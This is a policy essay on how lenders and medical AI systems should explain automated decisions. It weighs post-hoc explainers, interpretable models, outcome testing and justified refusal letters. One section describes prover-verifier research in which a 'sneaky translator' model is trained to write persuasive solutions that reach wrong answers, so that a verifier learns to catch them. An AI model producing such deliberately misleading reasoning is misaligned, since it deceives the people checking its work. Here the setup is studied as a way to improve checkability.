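The law mostly leaves firms free to choose their explainer, so a regulator could accept that freedom and focus on the reasons the explainer produces. A firm could use a deciding model of any complexity with a separate explainer. In return, it would have to give specific, accurate reasons for its decisions and would be held responsible if those reasons were wrong.

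Many of the arguments for this position appear in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by the US non-profit research group FinRegLab. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project, and seven technology companies took part, including the toolmakers H2O.ai and Fiddler. FinRegLab concluded from its own tests that some explainers give reliable information about important aspects of a model, provided the lender matches the tool to the model and the task. It also recorded the objections, and it didn't recommend a general mandate.

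### What stated reasons are for

Congress wanted refusal notices to deter discrimination, expose mistakes and teach borrowers about their credit. All three aims depend on the information the notice gives the applicant, so a separate explainer could in principle serve them as well as a scorecard does.

A duty to explain decisions can deter lenders from using some data before anyone applies, because a lender choosing inputs for its model has to consider how each would look in a letter to a customer, and perhaps in a newspaper. Some lenders told FinRegLab that they had left out cookie data and the channel through which an application arrived, even though their analysis showed that these predicted default, because they worried about how disclosure would look to customers, regulators and competitors. This is the lenders' own account, and it concerns awkward data rather than proven discrimination,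 but it suggests that having to give reasons can change how the deciding model is built as well as what customers are told.

The deterrent works only if the lender expects the explainer to identify embarrassing factors. FinRegLab warns that complicated models give lenders more room to hide them. A lender whose model uses 1,500 inputs has to condense its explanation far more than one whose model uses 15, and it can put an embarrassing input under a bland heading.

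Correcting mistakes is a more straightforward benefit. If a letter mentions a default on a student loan the applicant never had, she knows what to dispute. Without the letter she might never learn that the record existed.

Advice is harder, because the true reason for a refusal may be something the applicant can't change. A bankruptcy, for example, may be the main reason, but it stays on a US credit report for seven to ten years, so someone hoping to borrow next year would benefit more from hearing about something they can change. FinRegLab distinguishes explanations that are "true to the model", which help people find errors and discrimination, from those that are "true to the data", which describe what makes borrowers risky in general and may give better guidance for future applications to other lenders. A single short letter can't provide both equally well.

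*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that regulators may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, because customers, managers and supervisors need different things from an explanation. Separate explainers suit that approach because a firm can run more than one on the same decision, which also gives the firm several explanations to choose from.

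### How specific a reason must be

These purposes call for detail, and lenders have objected that the CFPB asked for more than the law requires. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) criticized the 2023 circular in which the agency said that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason for cutting someone's credit. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that advises businesses. They did not object to the circular's ban on ticking the nearest reason on a sample form, a rule that was already decades old. But they argued that the official commentary doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted, and that asking for the type of shop or the goods bought would in effect require it.

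The reply is that the type of shop is part of *what* the model scored. "Length of residence" identifies one fact that an applicant can check, but "purchasing history" could cover thousands of transactions. A lender can say which kind of purchase counted without explaining why people who make such purchases tend to default.

Mogilnicki and Stein make a stronger argument when they point to a tension between the two circulars. In 2022 the CFPB wrote that the same requirement applies whatever kind of model a lender uses, but in 2023 it called specificity particularly important for complex algorithms. The two statements can be reconciled if every lender must say enough to identify the factor, since a lender using unfamiliar data will need more words to do so. Neither circular is still in effect, but the disagreement over what counts as specific continues.

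The commentary limits what supporters of detailed explanations can demand under current law. In some models, using more of one's available credit raises the predicted risk in one situation and lowers it in another. As FinRegLab points out, a letter that mentions only "use of available credit over time" leaves the applicant unsure whether to borrow more or less. The commentary allows that letter, so a regulator who wanted lenders to state whether the applicant's use was too high or too low would have to change the commentary.

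More detail can also make explanations less stable. FinRegLab compares a complex model to a box of 128 crayons. Three lenders with slightly different explainer settings might report crimson, cherry and ruby as the main reason for the same refusal, while a lender that groups related inputs would report red. Grouping makes explanations more consistent and leaves room in the refusal letter for other reasons, but it is less useful to an applicant whose file contains an error in one of the grouped inputs.

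### Keeping the more accurate model

A separate explainer lets the firm keep whichever model predicts best. Supporters argue that this benefits applicants as well as lenders, because lenders with a more accurate model turn away fewer people who would have repaid and lend to fewer who will default. Another argument is inclusion, since about a fifth of US adults have too little credit history for the most widely used scores, as do almost 30 per cent of Black and Hispanic consumers. FinRegLab expects machine-learning models to help lenders assess some of these people using data such as the flow of money through their bank accounts.

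The inclusion argument is a weaker defence of complex models than it seems, because lenders can also put such data into traditional regression models, as FinRegLab notes. The accuracy argument depends on how much more accurate a complex model is than a well-designed interpretable one, and advocates of interpretable models say it is often no more accurate.

Supporters also reply that, in practice, if regulators accepted only reasons read directly from the model, they might rule out many models that people call interpretable. Some decision trees have 50 or 100 layers, so nobody can read a reason from them at a glance. According to FinRegLab, most lenders using machine learning probably rely on separate explainers for their refusal notices, including lenders whose models are supposed to be interpretable.

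The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for the authorities that oversee insurers, advises supervisors in its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) to require insurers to explain meaningfully the outcomes of the AI systems they use. It suggests that one way to do this is to make the deployment of a complex system "conditional on the accompanying deployment of explainability tools such as Shapley values" or LIME.

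In the same paragraph, IAIS also suggests that insurers could deploy only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It adds that insurers must consider and document the limitations of explainers, and that they could choose a simpler model where the risk is high or these tools are weak.

The guidance also includes a sample explanation for a customer, based on SHAP values. It attributes 40 per cent of the "impact" on the premium to driving history, 30 per cent to vehicle type and 20 per cent to location. The percentages have no plus or minus signs, so the customer can't tell whether her driving history raised or lowered her premium. She also can't tell which other driver the insurer compared her with. An insurer could use the recommended tool correctly and still send her an explanation that gives her nothing to dispute.

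Supporters of this approach must also decide how to treat systems that can't supply adequate reasons. The CFPB's 2022 circular would have barred lenders from using them. IAIS would allow some highly complex systems with other safeguards, such as human oversight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and propose waivers for models that fall slightly short on explanation but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Firms would have to test such models often, monitor their outputs and, for the most consequential uses, be ready to stop using them quickly. Waivers may be sensible for managing a bank's own risks, but someone refused a loan would lose the explanation because the model performed well on average.

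### People also explain themselves afterwards

A critic might call any explanation written after the decision, by a system that didn't make it, a rationalisation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that people rationalise all the time. A loan officer may favour a well-groomed applicant over a dishevelled one largely on first impressions, then sincerely give the applicant's finances as the reason. People are often wrong about their own motives, and the brain is largely a black box too.

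Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions and are concerned with the form those explanations take. When people justify an important decision, they usually pick out one decisive factor from three or four and defend it in a few sentences. A judge, for example, isn't expected to describe the neural activity behind a ruling. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to be closer to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which explains behaviour through beliefs and desires, than to a description of the machinery. An adverse action notice with four short reasons fits this preference rather well.

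Others defend a common standard on different grounds. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that public agencies should keep the existing human standard when they use AI. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, and a citizen can question it in ordinary language.

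Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people but denies that this is good enough. The hidden part of human judgement is similar from person to person, and people have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so their hidden workings may be unfamiliar. Hill's most dramatic example is a system whose hidden workings lead to human extinction, but the argument also covers discrimination. A model that decides on loans may disadvantage a group in a way nobody has thought to look for, whereas a loan officer's prejudice takes familiar forms. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situation.

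Hill's point about instability applies less to a credit model that stays fixed between updates than to AI in general. The point about unfamiliarity applies better, because Sudjianto and Burakov's model counted a 24-year credit history against an applicant, which few loan officers would think to do.

A simpler difference is that a lender can rerun a model, changing one item in a file to see whether the score moves, but can't do the same with a loan officer's past decision. Asking more of the model is reasonable when checking it is so much easier, especially as one flawed model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications. The comparison with people therefore answers the complaint that separate explanations come too late, but it doesn't excuse inaccurate explanations, which US credit law doesn't excuse in people either.

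### An explainer in someone else's hands

The explanations discussed so far come from the lender itself. An outside auditor can also run a separate explainer and check the lender's letter against the result, which is perhaps the best reason to want separation rather than just tolerate it.

Existing proposals do not go that far. FinRegLab reports that some in the industry want federal regulators to supervise the companies that sell models and tools, partly because examiners may be able to see trade secrets more easily than customers can. Some vendors would support a certification scheme run by a standard-setting body. Certification would help small lenders, which often buy a tool because they lack the expertise needed to check it. IAIS suggests that insurers' contracts with AI suppliers could provide for regular independent audits.

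Certifying a tool would leave the lender's choice of reference profile and reporting rule unchecked. FinRegLab discusses the stricter option of treating the explainer as a model in its own right and making the lender validate and monitor each use of it. That would cover the settings as well as the software, though the lender would still be checking its own work and the cost might be heavy for a small firm.

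### Training an explainer against an opponent

The most developed technical argument for separation comes from research on language models that solve mathematics problems. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained a single model both to get answers right and to write solutions that a weaker model could check. It reached about 60 per cent accuracy on school mathematics, against 80 per cent for a model trained only to be right. They called the loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid it by dividing the work:

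- The **solver** answers the problem. Kim and Lee train it only for correctness and then leave it alone.
- The **faithful translator** rewrites the solver's working so that it is easy to check, and must keep the solver's answer.
- The **sneaky translator** receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one.
- The **verifier** reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

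Let *x* be the problem, *y* its correct answer and *s* the solver's solution. The faithful translator turns *s* into τ(*s*), the sneaky one produces τ′(*s*, *y*), and *v* is the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1. The translators' joint reward is

$$R_T=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,r\bigl(v(x,\tau(s)),\,q\bigr)+r\bigl(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,q'\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *q* is 1 if the faithful translator kept the solver's answer and 0 if it didn't, and *q′* is 1 if the sneaky translator's answer is wrong. A translator that keeps to its role always gets a higher reward *r* than one that doesn't, and among those that do, the reward rises with the verifier's estimate. The verifier loses points whenever its estimate differs from the truth, whichever translator wrote the solution.

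Kim and Lee analyse a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translators then respond as well as they can. They prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy, exactly when three conditions hold: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier gives full marks to every faithful translation with a right answer, and the verifier gives zero to every solution with a wrong answer.

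The proof rests on whether any player would gain by changing its strategy. If a wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the verifier would be making a mistake that a better verifier would avoid. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could get a higher reward by changing it back. This appeals to a regulator because the verifier has trained against a translator that tries to deceive it, and because a faithful account of a wrong answer fails the check.

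However, the theorem places no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem would satisfy the conditions by checking only the final answer, even if the working above it were gibberish. In the experiments, the pressure to write clearly came from using a small verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with 7 billion for the solver and translators.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator added, a difference of about one problem. A single model trained to be both right and checkable, in Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method, was right 22.3 per cent of the time. The gap between this score and the others probably exaggerates the benefit of separation, because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main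 cause of its low score.

The translator was "faithful" only in the sense that it kept the solver's answer, which it did in 99.8 per cent of test cases. Kim and Lee also instructed it to use the solver's reasoning, but they didn't check during training whether it did. In one of their examples, it left out a step. The 
question was how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver worked out that today's figure was 126, added 42 and got 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave yesterday's 42, today's 126 and the answer 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two steps and the answer 126. A reader could tell the good explanation from the bad one only by adding the two figures.

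By this standard, a refusal letter would be faithful if it correctly reported that the lender had refused. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured.

Adapting the game to credit would be difficult because the training needs known correct answers. A mathematics problem has a known solution, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even if it did, the outcome would show only whether the refusal was a mistake. Training a translator to give the real reasons would require a set of refusals whose real reasons were already known.

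## The case for requiring the deciding model to be interpretable

The real reasons for an interpretable model's refusal are the terms of the calculation that produced the score, so nobody has to train an explainer to find them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is a reason to replace complicated models with interpretable ones instead of explaining them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to follow and for models whose owners keep them secret.

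### Rudin's argument

An explainer may build a simpler stand-in for the deciding model. If the stand-in matched the original perfectly, the lender could use it to make the decisions and discard the original. A simpler stand-in must therefore misdescribe the original somewhere. One that agrees with the deciding model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell from her letter whether she is one of them.

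A separate model that accurately predicts the deciding model's scores can still misrepresent how those scores are produced. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS might not use race at all, since age and criminal history are both correlated with race.

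Such errors harm the people being judged. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of items, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. A mistake can keep someone in prison for years, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. With a separate explainer, anyone looking for the fault has two models to check. Rudin also told a Philadelphia Fed conference that "explaining a black box gives it unnecessary authority".

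Rudin's case depends heavily on the claim that interpretable models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful columns, because a less accurate model also harms people. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to COMPAS's. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

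Rudin adds that a readable model can lead to better data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data.

### What interpretable credit models look like

FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* calls a model inherently interpretable if people can understand it well enough by inspection, without a second model. Developers usually achieve this by restricting the model before they train it.

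The traditional scorecard is the most familiar example, and software can now choose its points. One of Rudin's methods looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that predict well while using few items. The same idea works for lists of rules and small decision trees:

$$\min_{f}\ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of past cases, and the size of *f* is its number of rules or branches. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search can be slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

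An additive model replaces the scorecard's points with curves:

$$\text{log-odds}=b_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve that anyone can plot, such as risk against card utilisation. A popular additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), stores these curves as lookup tables and adds terms for selected pairs of inputs. An input's contribution is the applicant's value on its curve minus the reference profile's value. A pair term can show the joint effect of high debt and short credit history separately, whereas Shapley's rule would split it between the two inputs. The lender still has to decide whether to report the joint effect as one reason or two.

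The path through a small decision tree shows the reasons for its decision. In an example from FinRegLab, applicants borrowing less than $100,000 are low-risk if they have fewer than five credit cards, and those borrowing more are low-risk if they have fewer than three. An applicant with four cards who asks for $150,000 is high-risk because four cards is too many for a loan of that size.

Developers can also constrain trees so that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, by making the training software reject any split that would break this rule. A similar constraint on the age of a credit file would have stopped Sudjianto and Burakov's model from counting a 24-year history against an applicant, but it would also have made the model ignore a pattern that was real in their simulated data. Such constraints fix only the direction of an effect, so a model of several hundred constrained trees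 is still too complicated to read.

### The team that didn't send a black box

*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which asked teams to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked. The credit-scoring company FICO supplied data on home-equity credit lines. Rudin's team ignored the instructions and submitted a fully interpretable model, made of smaller models that a person could understand one at a time.

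The organisers had assumed that the problem required a black box, and Rudin and Radin ask how often lenders and others make the same assumption. One dataset can't show how common the assumption is, particularly a dataset made up of the tidy credit-file summaries that suit interpretable models best.

### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Several comparisons from 2026 test Rudin's claim about accuracy using AUC. For credit, AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

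The broadest credit comparison is *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Its interpretable benchmark was logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard. The other methods included CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees, and TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on other tables that takes a lender's past cases as examples. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) compared logistic regression with XGBoost, another tree-based method, on Taiwanese credit card data.

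Other researchers tested more flexible interpretable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared an EBM with the tree-based LightGBM on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) used small public datasets, including three clinical ones. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) used records from the Danish lender Nykredit to predict which existing borrowers would default. Its interpretable model was a logistic regression that took in each borrower's daily account history as a curve.

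| Comparison | Interpretable model | AUC | Complex model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.715 | CatBoost | 0.750 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.715 | TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
| Kanziga and colleagues, Taiwan | Logistic regression | 0.719 | XGBoost | 0.775 |
| Krishnamoorthy | EBM | 0.919 | LightGBM | 0.917 |
| Selbæk and Hammer | Additive model | 0.900 | Black-box models | 0.917 |
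| Brunholm and colleagues | Logistic regression on daily histories | 0.900 | XGBoost | 0.894 |

A gap of 0.035 can affect many applicants. Baesens and colleagues also report what share of the people each model flagged went on to default, and what share of defaulters it caught. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. At those average rates, a lender using logistic regression would catch 130 of them and refuse 215 people who would have repaid. With CatBoost it would catch 131 and wrongly refuse 166, and with TabPFN-3 it would catch 135 and wrongly refuse 158. This conversion is rough because the averages mix portfolios with different default rates and a real lender would set its cut-off by profit. Still, wrongly refusing about 50 more people in every thousand applicants is a lot to accept for a readable model.

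Interpretability may not require this loss of accuracy, though. Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, and Krishnamoorthy's EBM did about as well as LightGBM overall, although LightGBM was narrowly ahead on the 24 real datasets. The EBM's lookup tables were large, and Krishnamoorthy's more compact models lost between 0.006 and 0.014 in AUC, so a model that is easier to read in full may also be less accurate.

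The interpretable model in the Danish study scored higher than XGBoost, but it had daily records, while XGBoost received only averages of month-end figures. When Brunholm and colleagues restricted their own model to month-end figures, its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.892, about the same as XGBoost's. Even the difference between their full model and XGBoost was not statistically significant. The study supports Rudin's point that better data can matter more than a more complicated algorithm, but it doesn't show how XGBoost would have performed with the daily records.

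Across 1,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, Selbæk and Hammer's average difference of 0.017 would mean ranking 17 more pairs correctly. Their clinical datasets, which range from 270 to 768 patients, are too small to show whether that holds for any particular disease.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise that adds a correction from boosted trees to a scorecard. It matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. They also used the hybrid to predict who had a bank account in survey data from four East African countries, and measured how much of each prediction came from the scorecard. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction that relied heavily on the correction. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, because the scorecard's measured share shrinks when its own prediction is low. But a lender using such a hybrid would need to check whether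 the people who get the least interpretable decisions also have the least access to credit.

### Four reasons from hundreds of inputs

A lender that can read its model still has to decide what to write in a refusal letter. FinRegLab says that a linear regression with hundreds of inputs may be roughly as transparent as a conventional one. If that model refused an applicant, the lender could have an exact contribution for each of the hundreds of inputs but room for only four in the letter. It would also have to choose a reference profile and group related inputs, as it would with a black box.

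*Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, which sells machine-learning credit models, notes that lenders already use computers to produce reason codes after the decision, even for simple models. Zest AI sees no benefit to consumers in doing the calculations by hand. That is fair, but an auditor with a scorecard's points table can repeat the calculations without trusting the lender's software.

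Some readable models also produce reasons that sound absurd. In the Danish model, having more money available three months ago raises the predicted risk, while having more now lowers it. The two effects make sense together, because a borrower whose funds are shrinking is more worrying than one whose funds are growing. But a borrower who received a letter listing only the first effect would read that they used to have too much money. Reasons can also be hard to interpret when a model's inputs are themselves calculations. FinRegLab describes a model whose three most important features all depend on total debt, number of cards and credit score, so it is hard to say what effect any one of these quantities had.

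### Images, text and agents

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, goes further and claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. These models are neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of their training images. A radiologist can see which earlier scans the network matched to a new one, but not how it calculated the resemblance. A regulator who accepted such a network as interpretable would get much less explanation than a scorecard provides.

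Medical imaging needs scrutiny. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identifies the equipment and is not direct evidence of the patient's disease. Rudin concedes that a separate explanation would have exposed the problem, which suggests that explainers can help find faults even where they are too unreliable to tell a patient why the model flagged a scan.

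No interpretable model can read a doctor's notes or a bundle of bank statements as well as a large language model can. A lender could use the language model only to fill in a form and leave the decision to a scorecard. The reasons for the score would then be readable, but the applicant might still need to know why the language model recorded her income as irregular. Language-model agents pose a harder problem, because they can choose which documents to request and which questions to ask, and those choices affect what is in the file before it is scored. A rule that allowed only interpretable models would in effect ban agents from making such decisions.

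### Is exact attribution guesswork?

Zest AI objects to the idea that explanations of complex models are approximations. It agrees that LIME's explanations are, but its own Shapley-based methods work from the deciding model itself, and an existing algorithm calculates exact Shapley values for tree-based models.

This is a good answer to the first step of Rudin's argument, which concerns stand-in models. An attribution doesn't try to imitate the deciding model, so the warning about 90 per cent agreement doesn't apply to it. But even an exact attribution explains only one decision, not how the model would treat a different file. Selbæk and Hammer converted SHAP attributions into one curve per input, and the sum of the curves reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. An additive model with no pair terms is itself a sum of such curves, so they reproduce all of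 the variation in its predictions.

Zest AI also says that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", and that lenders who switched to more accurate machine-learning models often approved 40 per cent more Black and Hispanic applicants without a higher risk of default. But the company profits from such switches and doesn't compare its models with a carefully built additive model, and Krishnamoorthy's results make "almost always" hard to defend.

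### What a rule could say

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would allow the black box but require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Rudin accepts that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful systems.

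The stricter rule needs a definition of "equally well". Statistical significance is a poor standard, because almost any two models would look equal on a small enough test sample. A fixed margin would be clearer, but the regulator would have to decide how many more wrongly refused applicants to accept in exchange for an interpretable model.

The weaker rule avoids that decision, but it lets the firm build the interpretable model that its own model is compared against. A lender that wanted to keep its black box could train a plain logistic regression on monthly averages and report a large loss of accuracy. To prevent this, the regulator could require a well-tuned additive model with access to the same data as the black box, and let an outside team try to beat it.

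## The case for regulating test results or justifications instead

Some critics think regulators should stop asking how a model reached its output. One group argues that a regulator that can tell whether two models perform equally well could require firms only to prove that their models work, not to explain them. Another group would still require firms to give reasons, but those reasons would have to justify the decision, whether or not they describe the model.

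### Medicines nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London has made the performance argument in medicine, where it is most familiar. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. According to *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), London holds that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and that this doesn't change how they practise or what they owe their patients.

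London also thinks explanations can do harm. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand nearly everything that affects it, but medical theories are much less complete. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show they were wrong. London therefore trusts careful testing over a plausible explanation of why something should work, and calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

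Regulating test results can still be strict. London would limit each model to the tasks it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on varied populations, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking its accuracy after hospitals adopted it. That would be a big change in the United States. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, noted that most AI devices had reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

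Babic and colleagues also argue that requiring explanations from stand-in models would make matters worse. A doctor who reads such an explanation gets what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the device works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and people tend to turn any explanation into a story that makes them overconfident. A legal requirement would also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, even where others are more accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023) applied the argument to law, calling the explanations "insincere-by-design".

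Like Rudin's similar argument, the complaint about approximation applies mainly to stand-in models, but the worry about overconfidence applies to attributions as well.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, also writing in 2021, said that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not why it produced a particular result. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a scan on which an explainer has highlighted the kidney. The radiologist can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same pixels. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit models for bias.

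Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images. Each input in a patient's records has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction relied on body mass index and blood glucose can consider whether that makes sense. Credit files are similar, so we can learn little about letters refusing credit from the argument about scans.

### What a test result leaves out

London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as at lower risk than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. London argues that the model was right about who would die under standard care, but that using it to decide who needed care would be a mistake.

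That is a fair answer, but the model's ratings of people with asthma would have scored well in a test against hospital records. Somebody had to find out how asthma affected the ratings to see that the test measured the wrong thing. A trial of the model in use might also have revealed the problem, but only after doctors had started sending some of these patients home.

Even a well-designed test can't identify a model's individual mistakes. If a model reads 10,000 patients' scans and gets 95 per cent of them right, it misreads the other 500, and the test result, though accurate, gives none of those patients a reason to ask for a second look. Cinà and colleagues point out that an explanation sometimes can give such a reason, for instance by showing that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician finds it worrying.

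Cinà and colleagues think regulators can demand both thorough testing and explanations. They add that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and go out of date, and that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) similarly treats a model's accuracy, the faithfulness of its explanations and the benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

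The comparison with drugs has critics. Cinà and colleagues note that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users have to understand something about how the machines can fail. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue, against London, that the lethal prejudice could be a preference for accurate black boxes, since patients benefit only if clinicians accept a model's output and interpret it properly.

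The comparison is weaker still for credit. Patients take a drug because trials suggest that it helps patients, whereas a lender's tests show that its model helps the lender. Applicants who are wrongly refused bear much of the harm. The evidence is also worse, because the lender sees repayments only from people it accepted. It could lend to a random sample of applicants its model would refuse, but it would have to absorb the losses.

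The applicant also has a claim to an explanation. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when a model helps to allocate scarce medical resources, procedural fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. Babic and colleagues accept something close to this. If a model decided which patients would get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want it to be interpretable from the start, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Credit isn't scarce in quite the same way, but a credit model also distributes something people need.

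Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from an explanation and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That could expose a lender whose refusals fall unfairly on one group. It wouldn't help an applicant whose file wrongly includes a student loan default, because one bad record barely affects an average. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate in 2025, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. A lending model that refuses people automatically is harder to defend than a medical model whose mistakes a doctor may see.

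Babic and colleagues suggest letting users rerun a model with different inputs. An applicant could then remove the false default and see whether she would pass. This manual counterfactual search gives her information about her own case without anyone writing an explanation, but she has to suspect the right item first.

### Reasons that support the decision

Górski, writing in August 2026, wants lenders to tell applicants more but doesn't think they should do it through technical explanations. Developers built explainers to find faults in their own models. Górski describes research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages an explainer had highlighted. A lender that passes such output to a customer may satisfy a transparency rule without telling the customer anything useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

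The alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how a scientist came up with a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, which is the evidence for it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream is no evidence for it. Górski assigns the model's inner workings to the context of discovery and wants the letter to contain the justification. Polish judges rarely depart from the opinions of expert witnesses, but they can't justify a ruling merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should likewise have to give more than a credit agency's score.

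On this account, a justification sets out the facts, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and an argument from these to the decision. Górski also cites European guidelines under which the company should say which categories of data it used, why they were relevant, how it built any profile of the person and how that profile affected the decision.

Górski doesn't provide a sample letter, but the EU's Consumer Credit Directive suggests what one could rest on. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Suppose an applicant asks for €12,000 over four years, with repayments of €295 a month. A justified refusal might tell her that:

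- she takes home €1,900 a month and spends €1,480 on rent, bills and existing debts, so the loan would leave her with €125
- the lender requires at least €250 to be left over, as part of its duty to check that borrowers can repay
- 18 per cent of past borrowers with less than €250 left over fell behind, compared with 6 per cent of other borrowers
- she can correct these figures, ask an employee to review them, or apply for a loan with repayments of no more than €170 a month.

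A justification is far more useful to a loan applicant than a list of attributions, because she can check the arithmetic and dispute the rule as well as her data. Requiring justifications would also restrain lenders in a way that requiring faithful explanations doesn't. For example, a lender would struggle to justify counting a 24-year credit history against someone.

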